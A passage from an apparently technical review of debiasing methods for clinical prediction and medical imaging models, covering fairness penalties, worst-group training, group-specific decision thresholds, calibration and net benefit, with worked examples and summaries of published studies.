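Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, aims at worst-group performance instead of parity. It minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses, Σ_g q_g L_g, and updates the weights after each small batch of training examples:

q_g ← q_g × exp(ηL_g)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.7. With η = 1, the weights become 40% and 60% after one batch. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 12% and 88% after five batches.

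The worse-served group's loss should fall as its weight in training grows. But if its disease is harder to see in the images, its weight keeps growing even though the extra weight can't improve its results, and results for the other group may get worse.

### Penalties on health records

The largest test of fairness penalties in medical records came from Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They used three American databases:

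| Database | Patients | Outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospital records | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days |
| Insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days |
| Boston intensive care | 26,170 | Death in intensive care or in hospital, intensive-care stay of over three or over seven days |

They grouped patients by age, by sex and, where the data allowed, by race and ethnicity, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping. For each combination, they tried six penalties, which covered demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, each measured by average scores and by the whole distribution of scores. They tested each penalty at ten values of λ, from 0.001 to 10.

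Without a penalty, the models were fairly well calibrated in every group but ranked patients better in some groups than others. For readmission to the Stanford hospitals, AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for Asian patients.

The penalties usually brought the models closer to the intended form of parity. But with few exceptions, a heavier penalty for equalized odds or equal opportunity steadily lowered performance in every group, and calibration within groups generally got worse. One equal opportunity penalty was meant to reduce the difference between men and women, but at λ = 10 the measured difference was larger than with no penalty.

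Penalties for demographic parity had less predictable effects. Some reduced performance as much as the other penalties did, some changed little, and a few improved performance for one or more groups. In the clearest improvement, AUROC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69 when λ was 3.6. The Stanford data include about 450 Black patients who were readmitted, and the test set held a tenth of all patients, so this result depends on roughly 45 readmissions. The margin of error for each AUROC is therefore about 0.09, which is larger than the 0.03 gain.

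Two features of the design may have made the penalties look worse than they had to. Pfohl and colleagues chose the network's size and other settings for the model without a penalty, then kept them for the penalised models. They also acknowledge that imposing parity as a constraint, instead of adding a penalty to the loss, might have reduced performance less. The general pattern appeared in so many combinations that neither point casts doubt on it.

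### Chest X-rays and levelling down

Zhang and colleagues found much the same in two large collections of chest X-rays. They tested four methods that aim at equalized odds, including one that uses an adversary, and three that aim to improve results for the worst-served group, including GroupDRO and Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a second one with more weight on the images the first got wrong.

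None of these debiasing methods significantly beat simple data balancing on any measure. Just Train Twice and a similar method seemed to worsen both performance and calibration. Balancing sometimes improved on ordinary training and on training a separate model for each group.

The team then raised λ step by step for three of the equalized odds methods. The gaps in sensitivity and specificity between ethnic groups reached zero only at large values of λ, where AUROC had dropped sharply and calibration had worsened in every group. No group gained overall at any value of λ, because every rise in sensitivity came with a fall in specificity.

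The group that parity was supposed to help lost too, which makes this worse than levelling down, in which the better-served group loses and nobody gains. A parity measure can't detect the problem. For example, a classifier that labels every patient healthy has a sensitivity of 0% in all groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity perfectly.

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, examined whether the disappointing results extended beyond X-rays. They trained more than 7,000 models, using 11 training methods on ten collections of medical images, including skin photographs, brain scans and retinal images. They then ranked the methods for each collection and patient grouping. No method's average rank was significantly better than that of ordinary training, whether the ranking used overall AUROC, AUROC in the worst-served group or the AUROC gap.

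Some of the methods may still be useful despite this result. The test compares ranks, which ignore the size of an improvement. With 11 methods and the benchmark's 20 combinations of dataset and grouping, one method must also beat another by an average of more than three places to pass. A method that helped a little everywhere, or a lot with one kind of bias, could easily fail. Zong and colleagues raise the second possibility, noting that each method addresses a particular cause of bias while real data usually mix several.

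SWAD ranked first for both overall and worst-group AUROC, although it was not designed to improve fairness. It averages many versions of the network saved during training, which tends to make a model more robust, and it needs no group labels. It improved results for all groups but sometimes widened the gap between them, and in those cases it would score worse on a parity measure.

### Emergency admissions

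More recent studies have reported more favorable results for debiasing. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. They used data from 160,016 visits to a general hospital in Boston and 22,222 visits to the city's children's hospital, and repeated each experiment 100 times with different splits of the data.

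Lett and colleagues tried two debiasing methods. The first adjusts the scores of a trained model until predicted and observed risks differ by at most one percentage point in each group and score range, except in very small groups. The second trains the model for both high balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and a low rate of missed admissions in the worst-served group. They did not try to equalise miss rates across groups, because a model can do that by getting worse for some patients.

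In both hospitals, AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the baseline. The gains were real but modest:

| | General hospital | Children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Average calibration error across groups | 0.083 → 0.065 | 0.111 → 0.080 |
| Average share of admissions missed across groups | 14.2% → 12.5% | 10.8% → 10.2% |

The groups were combinations of race, ethnicity and gender, such as Asian women. When the first method protected race and gender separately instead, calibration error in the general hospital fell only to 0.074.

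In the children's hospital, the method for reducing missed admissions did lower the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.67 to 0.64. This curve plots precision, the share of flagged patients who are admitted, against sensitivity at every threshold. The drop was mostly at very high thresholds, where the model flags only the patients with the highest predicted risk. At thresholds where the model caught more than half of admissions, precision was almost unchanged.

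A model can miss fewer admissions just by flagging more people, and a stable AUROC does not rule that out. The training did penalise this, though, because extra false alarms reduce balanced accuracy.

### A penalty for the worst errors

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) combined a penalty with a focus on the worst-served group in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*. In each batch of 64 images, their method finds the group whose ill patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score. The groups can be defined by age, race or sex, so one penalty covers all three.

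For the first of these groups the margin is

log Σ_healthy exp(s) + log Σ_ill, worst group exp(−s)

where s is a patient's score before the network converts it to a probability. The first sum runs over all healthy patients in the batch and is dominated by those with the highest scores. The second runs over the ill patients in the worst-served group and is dominated by those with the lowest. The margin is therefore large when ill patients in that group score below healthy patients, and the penalty applies only when it is above zero. A mirror-image term covers the group with the most alarming scores among its healthy patients.

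This penalty trains the model to separate ill from healthy patients better. AUROC also measures that separation, which may explain why the penalty lowered it so little. The team compared the penalty with five other methods on 3,300 retinal maps for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays. In the table, disparity is the team's measure of unequal sensitivity and false positive rates, averaged over age, race and sex. Lower values are better.

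| Method | Glaucoma: disparity | Glaucoma: change in AUROC | X-rays: disparity | X-rays: change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | (0.845) | 0.254 | (0.749) |
| Adaptive balancing of batches | 0.330 | −0.028 | 0.195 | −0.009 |
| GroupDRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Adversary | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
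| Reducing group information | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
| Worst-group penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The new method has the lowest disparity and the smallest loss of AUROC on both datasets. Its AUROC advantage over GroupDRO and the adversary is tiny, and on the X-rays it is smaller than the standard errors. Its advantage in disparity is more convincing. Every fairness method lost some AUROC, though, and Kurian and colleagues report that a larger λ improves fairness further but lowers AUROC more.

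The disparity measure uses ratios between the worst and best groups, so it can improve when false positive rates rise in every group. Suppose sensitivity is 80% in one group and 72% in the other, with false positive rates of 20% and 10%. The disparity is 1 − (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.30. If both false positive rates rose by 20 points, to 40% and 30%, the disparity would fall to about 0.18. Judging a method therefore requires the error rates as well as the disparity.

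Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) had already reported small losses in AUROC with a related method in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to rank ill patients above healthy ones, and updated them using the group on which the networks performed worst. The fairness gap narrowed in 15 of 17 comparisons in X-rays and eye photographs, usually by more than 35%. AUROC changed by less than 1% in 11 of the 17. The largest loss was 2.5%, for COVID-19 in groups defined by age and race together, and the largest gain was 2.3%, for glaucoma. But the gap between racial groups in detecting abnormal chest X-rays widened by 32%.

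### Ensembles with a minimum sensitivity

Small groups pose a practical problem for all these methods, because measuring unfairness reliably requires holding back data from training, and small groups have too little to spare. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) addresses this with an ensemble, a set of 21 classifiers that vote. Each classifier holds back a different part of the data and uses it to enforce fairness, so every patient's data contributes to both training and fairness. The classifiers share most of one network, which keeps the ensemble almost as fast as a single model.

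Requiring a minimum sensitivity for every group, instead of parity, rules out a classifier that labels everyone healthy. Three classifiers that each catch 70% of cases and make independent errors catch 78% by majority vote, but if each catches 40%, the majority catches only 35%. Voting helps only when each classifier catches more than 50% of cases, so the team requires a sensitivity above 50% in every group.

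A small validation set demands a safety margin. To be about 95% sure of reaching 50% on new patients, a classifier needs a validation sensitivity of

0.5 + 0.5 × 1.645 × √(1/m + 1/n)

where m and n are the numbers of ill patients from the smallest group in the validation and test sets. With 60 in each, this comes to 65%.

Rystrøm and colleagues found the best accuracy each method reached at each required minimum sensitivity from 50% to 100%, and used the average as its score. For skin disease, with only 60 ill patients in the smallest group, ordinary training scored 51.3%, a plain ensemble 57.0% and the fair ensemble 67.7%. For skin cancer the scores were 65.7%, just under 70% and 71.1%, so most of the improvement came from voting rather than the fairness requirement. For glaucoma, where they aimed at equal opportunity, plain ensembles were slightly more accurate, but the fair ensemble reduced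 the sensitivity gap from 6 points to under 5 and lost less than one point of accuracy.

### Do foundation models change the picture?

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. In *FairMedFM*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 20 of these models on 17 medical imaging datasets and found bias throughout. Different models tended to show the same disparities on the same dataset, which suggests that the data matter more than the choice of model. Existing debiasing methods had limited effect when the team adapted the models by adjusting a small share of their parameters.

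Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with one foundation model, DINOv2. They adapted it 960 times to detect skin cancer and glaucoma, using three penalties for equalized odds over a range of λ. With these penalties, two groups can still differ greatly in the features behind their scores, because the differences can cancel out and leave the average scores equal. The team therefore added its own penalty to reduce the differences in each feature.

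Each family of models was judged by its Pareto frontier, summarized as the area under the frontier with balanced accuracy on one axis and the equalized odds gap on the other. This area can't exceed 0.5.

| | Skin cancer | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.225 | 0.239 |
| One of three existing penalties | 0.234 to 0.250 | 0.247 to 0.253 |
| Existing penalty plus the new one | 0.254 to 0.262 | 0.255 to 0.259 |

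The methods rank in the same order in both tasks, but the comparison favours the more complicated ones. Ordinary training had a single setting, each existing penalty had five, and each combination had 25. Extra settings can enlarge the area under a frontier but never shrink it, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts. Giving ordinary training 25 settings too would have been a fairer test.

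In each family, the researchers also looked for the model and threshold with the smallest gap among those with balanced accuracy within one point of ordinary training. For skin cancer, adding the new penalty to one of the old ones reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 4.2, with balanced accuracy almost unchanged at 82%. They picked these models using the test data, so the results show that good models existed in each family, but a developer, who must choose before seeing the test results, might not find them.

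### Why the findings differ

Much of the difference between these findings comes from how strictly parity was enforced. The same classifier can lose little accuracy under partial parity and much more under full parity. A model satisfies equalized odds at every threshold only if the curve of sensitivity against false positive rate is identical in all groups, which also makes their AUROCs equal. In the Stanford readmission data, AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across groups. Unless the model can improve for Black patients, identical curves require it to get worse for everybody else. Pfohl and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues set λ high enough to approach full parity. By contrast, the worst-group penalty reduced disparity by only 36% on the glaucoma maps and 50% on the X-rays.

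The result also depends on the aim of debiasing. In the emergency-admissions study and the fair ensembles, the aim was to reduce errors in the worst-served group or to guarantee a minimum level of performance. Making predictions worse for other groups does not help achieve either aim.

Results also depend on how researchers choose the final model. Zhang and colleagues initially picked the models with the best AUROC in the worst-served group. This rule selected models with a small λ, so the equalized odds methods looked almost harmless but didn't close the gaps either. The harm became visible only when the team looked at every value of λ. Kurian's team chose λ to balance fairness against AUROC, which partly explains their small loss of AUROC.

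Changing the rule for selecting a model can improve performance for the worst-served group without any debiasing method. Zong and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers with various settings and compared ways of choosing among them. One rule considered only models on the Pareto frontier between groups and chose the one with the highest AUROC in the worst-served group. It did significantly better for that group than the usual rule of choosing the highest overall AUROC, and overall AUROC was not significantly lower. If researchers selected debiased models by the Pareto rule but the baseline by overall performance, they would credit the debiasing method with a gain that came from selection.

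A weak baseline has a similar effect. Data balancing was the hardest method to beat on chest X-rays, but the table above includes no classifier with simple balancing by group. Lin, Li and colleagues did test oversampling and report that their method outperformed it. The right baseline for an ensemble is another ensemble, which the OxEnsemble study includes.

### What a stable AUROC can hide

Many of the favourable results rely on AUROC, which ignores both calibration and the decision threshold. In the two-score example above, a penalty lowered the score of group B's high scorers from 0.6 to 0.45. If the hospital still flags patients at 0.5 or more, it stops flagging these patients, and AUROC can miss this change.

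| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, group A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, group B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, all patients | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Average score of ill patients, A and B | 0.40 and 0.53 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| Sensitivity, A and B | 60% and 86% | 60% and 0% |
| Accuracy, group B | 75% | 65% |

The model is now perfectly fair by the measure the penalty uses, and its AUROC has not fallen, but it no longer flags anyone in group B. A threshold of 0.4 would restore all the original decisions, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

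Real models rarely fail so completely, but Zhang and colleagues warn that training for equalized odds typically shifts the effective threshold for one or more groups. If a guideline recommends treatment at a 10% risk, a distorted score means that some patients get treatment at a higher or lower risk than intended. Similar AUROCs can also hide a gap that was there from the start, as they did for Black and White patients in the X-ray classifier described earlier. Kurian and colleagues therefore measured disparity at a fixed threshold, while Lin, Li and colleagues measured both fairness and performance by ranking alone.

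AUROC is also insensitive to mistakes among the few patients with the highest scores, which is consistent with the loss of precision in the children's hospital. The hospital's test sets held about 1,800 admissions and 9,300 discharges. If a high threshold flagged 180 of the admitted children and 20 of the others, precision would be 90%. If retraining then gave very high scores to another 100 children who went home, precision would fall to 60%, but AUROC would fall by only about 0.01. The change would matter little to a hospital that used the model to make a long list of possible admissions, but a hospital that reserved beds only for the children with the highest scores would hold many of those beds for children who didn't need them.

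## Can different decision thresholds close the gap?

A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't retrain it, but it can change the decision threshold, including setting a different one for each group of patients. Separate thresholds can equalise the groups' error rates at almost no expense, but they don't make the classifier any better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. Whether patients benefit depends on what caused the gap.

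### Gaps in ranking and gaps at the threshold

Sometimes a classifier ranks patients less well in one group. The classifier with three scores described at the start has an AUROC of 0.88 in group A and 0.73 in group B. At its threshold of 50%, it catches 80% of ill patients in group A with a false positive rate of 5%, which no threshold achieves in group B. The hospital could lower the false positive rate in group B to 5% by flagging only three quarters of the patients with the top score, but it would then catch 30% of the ill patients there. Closing a gap like this without harming group A requires a better classifier, which may need data from more patients in group B or another measurement.

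A gap can also appear when the classifier ranks patients equally well in both groups, if one group's scores are lower overall. Suppose an X-ray shows no shadow, a faint shadow or a clear shadow, and the disease is four times as common in group D as in group E. With 1,000 patients in each group, the numbers are:

| X-ray | Score in D | D, ill | D, healthy | Score in E | E, ill | E, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
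| No shadow | 8% | 40 | 480 | 2% | 10 | 570 |
| Faint shadow | 20% | 60 | 240 | 5% | 15 | 285 |
| Clear shadow | 56% | 100 | 80 | 21% | 25 | 95 |
| Total | | 200 | 800 | | 50 | 950 |

Shadows are equally informative in the two groups. In each group, for example, half of the ill patients have a clear shadow, compared with a tenth of the healthy ones. AUROC is therefore 0.76 in both. But with a shared threshold of 10%, the hospital follows up faint shadows only in group D. Sensitivity is 80% in group D and 50% in group E, and the false positive rates are 40% and 10%. If the hospital lowers the threshold for group E to 5%, the two groups have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate, without retraining.

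### Which kind of gap is more common?

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared patient groups in 133 classifiers, using 702,206 images from ten public collections. They started from 13 publicly available encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They left the encoders unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers for each disease or finding. Of the resulting classifiers, 117 detect one of 13 findings in chest X-rays, and the rest detect skin cancer or glaucoma. The team gave each classifier a single threshold for all patients, set so that it caught 80% of cases in validation data.

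The gap is the highest group value minus the lowest. It can't be negative, so random variation produces a gap even if the classifier performs equally well for every group. If four groups all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the measured gap is about 0.04 on average.

The team estimated the gap expected by chance in three steps:

1. They drew patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they had as many as before. Each patient came with all of their images.
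2. They subtracted each group's original result from its result in the new sample, which left only random variation, and took the highest remainder minus the lowest.
3. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

A gap counted as significant if very few of the 1,000 samples produced one as large, after a correction for the number of models tested. Resampling patients instead of images matters because images of the same person tend to look alike. When the researchers shuffled the race labels among patients, so that only chance differences remained, a test that treated every image as independent gave a P-value below 0.05 for 52% of the gaps in false positive rate. The test that resampled patients did so for 5%, the rate expected by chance.

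Two of the hospitals, in Boston and at Stanford, had recorded their patients' race. The results for the 117 chest X-ray models were:

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant race gap in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
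| Median gap in false positive rate expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |

The race gap in AUROC was significant in 40 models when the team pooled patients from both hospitals, but in none when it analyzed each hospital separately. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so part of the apparent race gap in the pooled data was a difference between hospitals.

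A lower false positive rate did not mean that a group was better off. Among Boston patients under 40, for every 100 X-rays without the finding, the models typically raised 13 false alarms for Hispanic patients and 28 for White patients. But they detected only 50 of every 100 findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70 in White patients. Lower scores in one group would produce this pattern. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a similar pattern for another X-ray model, which wrongly flagged fewer healthy patients in the groups where it wrongly cleared a larger number of ill patients.

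Changing how the encoders were trained made little difference. Lotfinia's team built another 299 X-ray models, mostly from encoders they had trained in various ways. The typical gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 9.6 points for encoders trained on race-balanced images, 9.2 for the public encoders, and 9.3 for an untrained encoder with random weights.

Some gaps also appeared in AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Even within the same hospital, AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models. At one Spanish hospital, it differed significantly between the sexes in 8 of 54 models, nearly all of them for an enlarged heart.

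The evidence that race groups differ at the threshold is convincing, but the evidence that they don't differ in ranking is weaker. In Boston, an AUROC gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant even before the correction for multiple tests, so a difference between AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.79 could easily go undetected. The researchers checked the test by adding random noise to the smallest group's scores. Noise that produced a typical AUROC gap of 0.042 gave a P-value below 0.05 only 25% of the time.

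False positive rates are easier to compare than sensitivity because most X-rays don't show any given finding, and sensitivity is calculated only from the much smaller number that do. Sensitivity showed no significant race gap in either hospital, although it also depends on the shared threshold. Some of the contrast between AUROC and false positive rate may therefore come from the number of images available for each. The 117 models also share patients and encoders, so their results are far from independent.

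Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. This is sensible because checking a threshold takes little work. However, they did not test whether changing thresholds closes the gaps or whether patients would benefit.

### How to set a threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this for any existing classifier. The method needs only the scores, group membership and true diagnoses of a sample of patients:

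1. For each group, calculate the sensitivity and false positive rate at every possible threshold. Plotting one against the other gives that group's ROC curve.
2. For equal opportunity, choose a target sensitivity and find the threshold that reaches it in each group. Try other targets and keep the one whose errors do the least harm overall.
3. For equalized odds, look for a combination of sensitivity and false positive rate that every group can reach.
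4. If no single threshold gives a group that combination, mix two thresholds. Flag everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and flag the patients in between at random with a fixed probability.

In group D, for example, following up every faint shadow gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%, and following up none gives 50% and 10%. Flipping a coin to decide whether to follow up each patient with a faint shadow gives 65% and 25%.

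If the groups' ROC curves coincide, as they do for groups D and E, the hospital can achieve equalized odds without randomizing decisions. Otherwise, the group whose scores rank patients least accurately limits how low the error rates can be for every group. In the three-score example, group A would have to accept group B's higher error rates.

Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because a classifier that works badly for one group hurts the decision maker, who then has a reason to improve it. That makes sense for a bank, which loses money when it lends to the wrong people. But in a hospital, most of the harm would fall on the patients in group A.

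Small groups are a problem here too, because a sensitivity of 80% estimated from 50 ill patients has a margin of error of about 11 points.

### What happened in clinical data

Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, tested seven ways of adjusting a trained model's output. They used eight datasets, four of them medical, on diabetes, heart disease, depression and medical spending. With three types of model, they looked at 17 combinations of dataset and patient trait, such as age in the diabetes data. The average results were:

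| Method | What it does | Gaps between groups | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds adjustment (Hardt and colleagues) | Sets group thresholds for equalized odds | Much smaller | Clearly worse |
| GSTAR | Learns group thresholds that balance fairness and accuracy | Much smaller | Worse |
| PSTA | Moves the disadvantaged group's threshold until its sensitivity matches the whole population's | Smaller | Slightly worse |
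| Reject option | Reverses decisions close to the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group | Smaller | Almost unchanged |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Adjusts probabilities to equalise the share of missed cases | No better, or larger | Somewhat worse |
| FACT | Reverses decisions to meet a fairness requirement | Larger | Much worse |
| Multiaccuracy boost | Corrects errors repeatedly without knowing the group | Smaller | Much worse |

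Dang and colleagues recommend PSTA and the reject option as the best balanced methods. In medical datasets where one outcome was far more common than the other, GSTAR performed poorly if the disadvantaged group was small, probably because it had to estimate that group's scores from too few people. The adjustments also tended to reduce performance more in medical data than elsewhere.

Equalising results for one trait can make them less equal for another. The reject option widened the equalized odds gap for some trait it did not target in 36% of cases, and PSTA did so in 18%. If a hospital sets a threshold of 0.45 for women and 0.55 for men, it will flag a White woman who scores 0.47 but not a Black man who scores 0.53. If many White women and Black men score between the two thresholds, narrowing the gap between the sexes widens the one between races. Dang and colleagues found such side effects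 more often in the medical datasets.

A hospital can sometimes adjust thresholds without using race. Lotter, in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), reduced a race gap in missed disease by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view, meaning whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. This remedy is attractive because patients with the same view get the same threshold, whatever their race. It probably can't remove the whole gap, though. When Lotfinia's team compared race groups within the same hospital and view, the false positive rate still differed significantly in 102 of the 117 models.

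### The harm ratio behind a threshold

Dang's team measured performance by balanced accuracy and by the F1 score. Neither uses a clinical judgement of how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, but a decision threshold implies one. Suppose that flagging an ill patient does b units of good and flagging a healthy one does h units of harm. Flagging someone with a risk of p is worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h. At the threshold t, the two are equal, so

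h / b = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 10% gives a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one to nine, meaning one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. At 5%, the ratio is one to nineteen.

Net benefit uses this ratio to combine both kinds of error in one number. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, give the standard formula:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

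TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N patients. The agreed harm ratio determines t, which stays the same when a hospital evaluates a different threshold.

If doctors have agreed on a 10% threshold for group E, the classifier correctly flags 25 ill patients and wrongly flags 95 healthy ones per 1,000 patients, for a net benefit of 25 − 95 / 9 = 14.4. Lowering the threshold to 5% to match group D gives 40 − 380 / 9 = −2.2, which is worse than flagging nobody. The change finds 15 more cases but causes 285 more false alarms. That is 19 false alarms for each extra case, although the doctors had agreed that finding a case is worth nine. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this loss because it is 70% at both thresholds.

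If the hospital considers a missed case as bad as nineteen false alarms, it should use a 5% threshold in group D as well, which would mean flagging everyone there. With thresholds of 5% for group E and 10% for group D, a patient in group E with a 5% risk gets follow-up care, while a patient in group D with an 8% risk does not. Using different thresholds for groups whose scores are equally well calibrated always means valuing the same errors differently.

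### Correcting a score or overriding a guideline

Now suppose that the classifier gives group E the same scores as before, but they are too low. The disease is really as common there as in group D, so 20% of patients with a faint shadow are ill instead of 5%. This changes the effect of a lower threshold:

| Group E, per 1,000 patients | Scores are right | Scores are too low |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a faint shadow who are ill | 5% | 20% |
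| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate at 10% | 50% and 10% | 50% and 10% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate at 5% | 80% and 40% | 80% and 40% |
| Net benefit with a threshold of 10% | 14.4 | 91.1 |
| Net benefit with a threshold of 5% | −2.2 | 124.4 |

If group E's scores are too low, a 5% threshold for that group follows the guideline, because everyone it flags has a true risk above 10%. If the scores are right, the same threshold overrides the guideline by also flagging patients whose risk is between 5% and 10%. AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate are identical in the two cases, so a hospital can't use them to tell which case it has. Lotfinia and colleagues compared only these three measures, so a hospital would have to check calibration in each group to learn whether the gaps they found call for different thresholds.

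*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the correction in general terms. If a guideline recommends treatment at a risk of t, the hospital should set each group's threshold at the score where the group's observed risk reaches t. If the group's scores are calibrated, that score is t.

Pfohl's team tested this on the decision to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. American guidelines base that decision on the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, with important cut-offs at 7.5% and 20%. The team trained models on insurance records of patients aged 40 to 75. They compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, fairness penalties, and training meant to improve predictions for the worst-served group.

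No alternative to ordinary training gave any group a greater net benefit once the thresholds were corrected for calibration. A weak penalty for violating equalized odds sometimes appeared to help, but only because the ordinary model overestimated risk and the penalty happened to reduce that overestimate. A strong penalty lowered net benefit in every group, mostly by distorting the scores. Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the loss, but the gaps in error rates returned and were at least as large as under ordinary training.

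Pfohl and colleagues therefore advise against putting fairness into the training objective when the outcome is reliably recorded and the hospital can choose its thresholds freely. They recommend a model that predicts well and is calibrated for every group, with thresholds that reflect the benefits and harms of treatment. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 papers that measure fairness, robustness or similar properties, and found that only the paper by Pfohl and colleagues made a specific recommendation on how to use such a measure to improve a system overall.

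Training for net benefit itself doesn't reliably help either, compared with ordinary training followed by a sensible threshold. Gorgels and colleagues tried it on heart disease data and 44 other datasets. On average, the simplest type of model did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance, and two more flexible types did slightly worse.

### Miscalibration from leaving out ethnicity

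A model that doesn't use ethnicity can produce miscalibrated scores when risk differs between ethnic groups for reasons its other inputs don't capture. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening in the United States. Without race and ethnicity, the model underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would get one expected to do them more harm than good. A hospital could add ethnicity to the model or correct the threshold for each group. Both remedies use ethnicity in a medical decision, which the law may restrict.

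A British study found the same problem. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, predicted diabetes within five years for 477,558 people, so that doctors could refer those with a risk of 15% or more to a lifestyle programme. Ordinary net benefit is a poor way to compare groups, because a policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, however ill its members are. They proposed a version that includes how common the disease is:

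subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here π is the share of the group who would develop the disease without treatment, and λ is the share of those cases that treatment prevents. The paper uses a λ of 0.58, based on a trial of a lifestyle programme. If λ were 1, treatment would prevent every case in the group.

The results per 10,000 people were:

| | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 9,380 | 9,801 |
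| Refer by a model that includes ethnicity | 9,435 | 9,808 |

The model helped both groups and narrowed the gap by 48. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian people and gave them 32 fewer units of benefit, more than half of their gain. Referring a random 5% of people would also have narrowed the gap, by 25, but only by harming both groups.

### When one threshold isn't enough

Calibration does not guarantee that a model serves a group well. If a disease affects 8% of a group and the model gives every member a score of 8%, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 10% misses everyone who is ill. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem. No threshold can fix it, because the model gives ill and healthy patients the same score.

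The case for a single risk threshold also assumes that errors do equal harm in every group. If a treatment works better or has worse side effects in one group, the reasoning behind the guideline supports a different threshold for that group. Evidence of such a difference should come from studies of the treatment, since a gap in the classifier's error rates doesn't show that the harms differ.

Limited capacity is another reason to consider different thresholds. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied lung cancer screening for 480,488 people. The usual threshold for a scan is a six-year risk of 1.5%, at which their models select just under 5% of people. They then supposed that the health service could scan only 3%, or only 1%, so that some people who would benefit from a scan must go without. To get the greatest total benefit, the service should raise the threshold equally for everyone. It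 could instead raise it less for people in the most deprived fifth of the population, who have the most lung cancer.

The researchers calculated the best available compromises between total benefit and benefit for the most deprived fifth. With scans for 3% of people, switching from the option with the most total benefit to the one with the most benefit for the most deprived fifth raised that fifth's benefit by 4.2 units per 10,000 people and lowered the whole population's by 0.8. With scans for only 1%, the gain was 2.8 and the loss was 0.7. A health service might reasonably accept that loss. It could also pay for more scans, and with enough for everyone above 1.5%, it would not have to choose between the two aims.

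## What if the classifier predicts the wrong outcome?

A hospital can correct scores that are too low for one group only if it knows how many people in that group are really ill. Usually its only evidence is the label, the outcome recorded for each patient, such as a diagnosis code. The label is the third kind of debiasing target. If the label misses more illness in one group, a classifier can be accurate and fair when measured against the label and still underestimate illness in that group.

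### A classifier that passes every test

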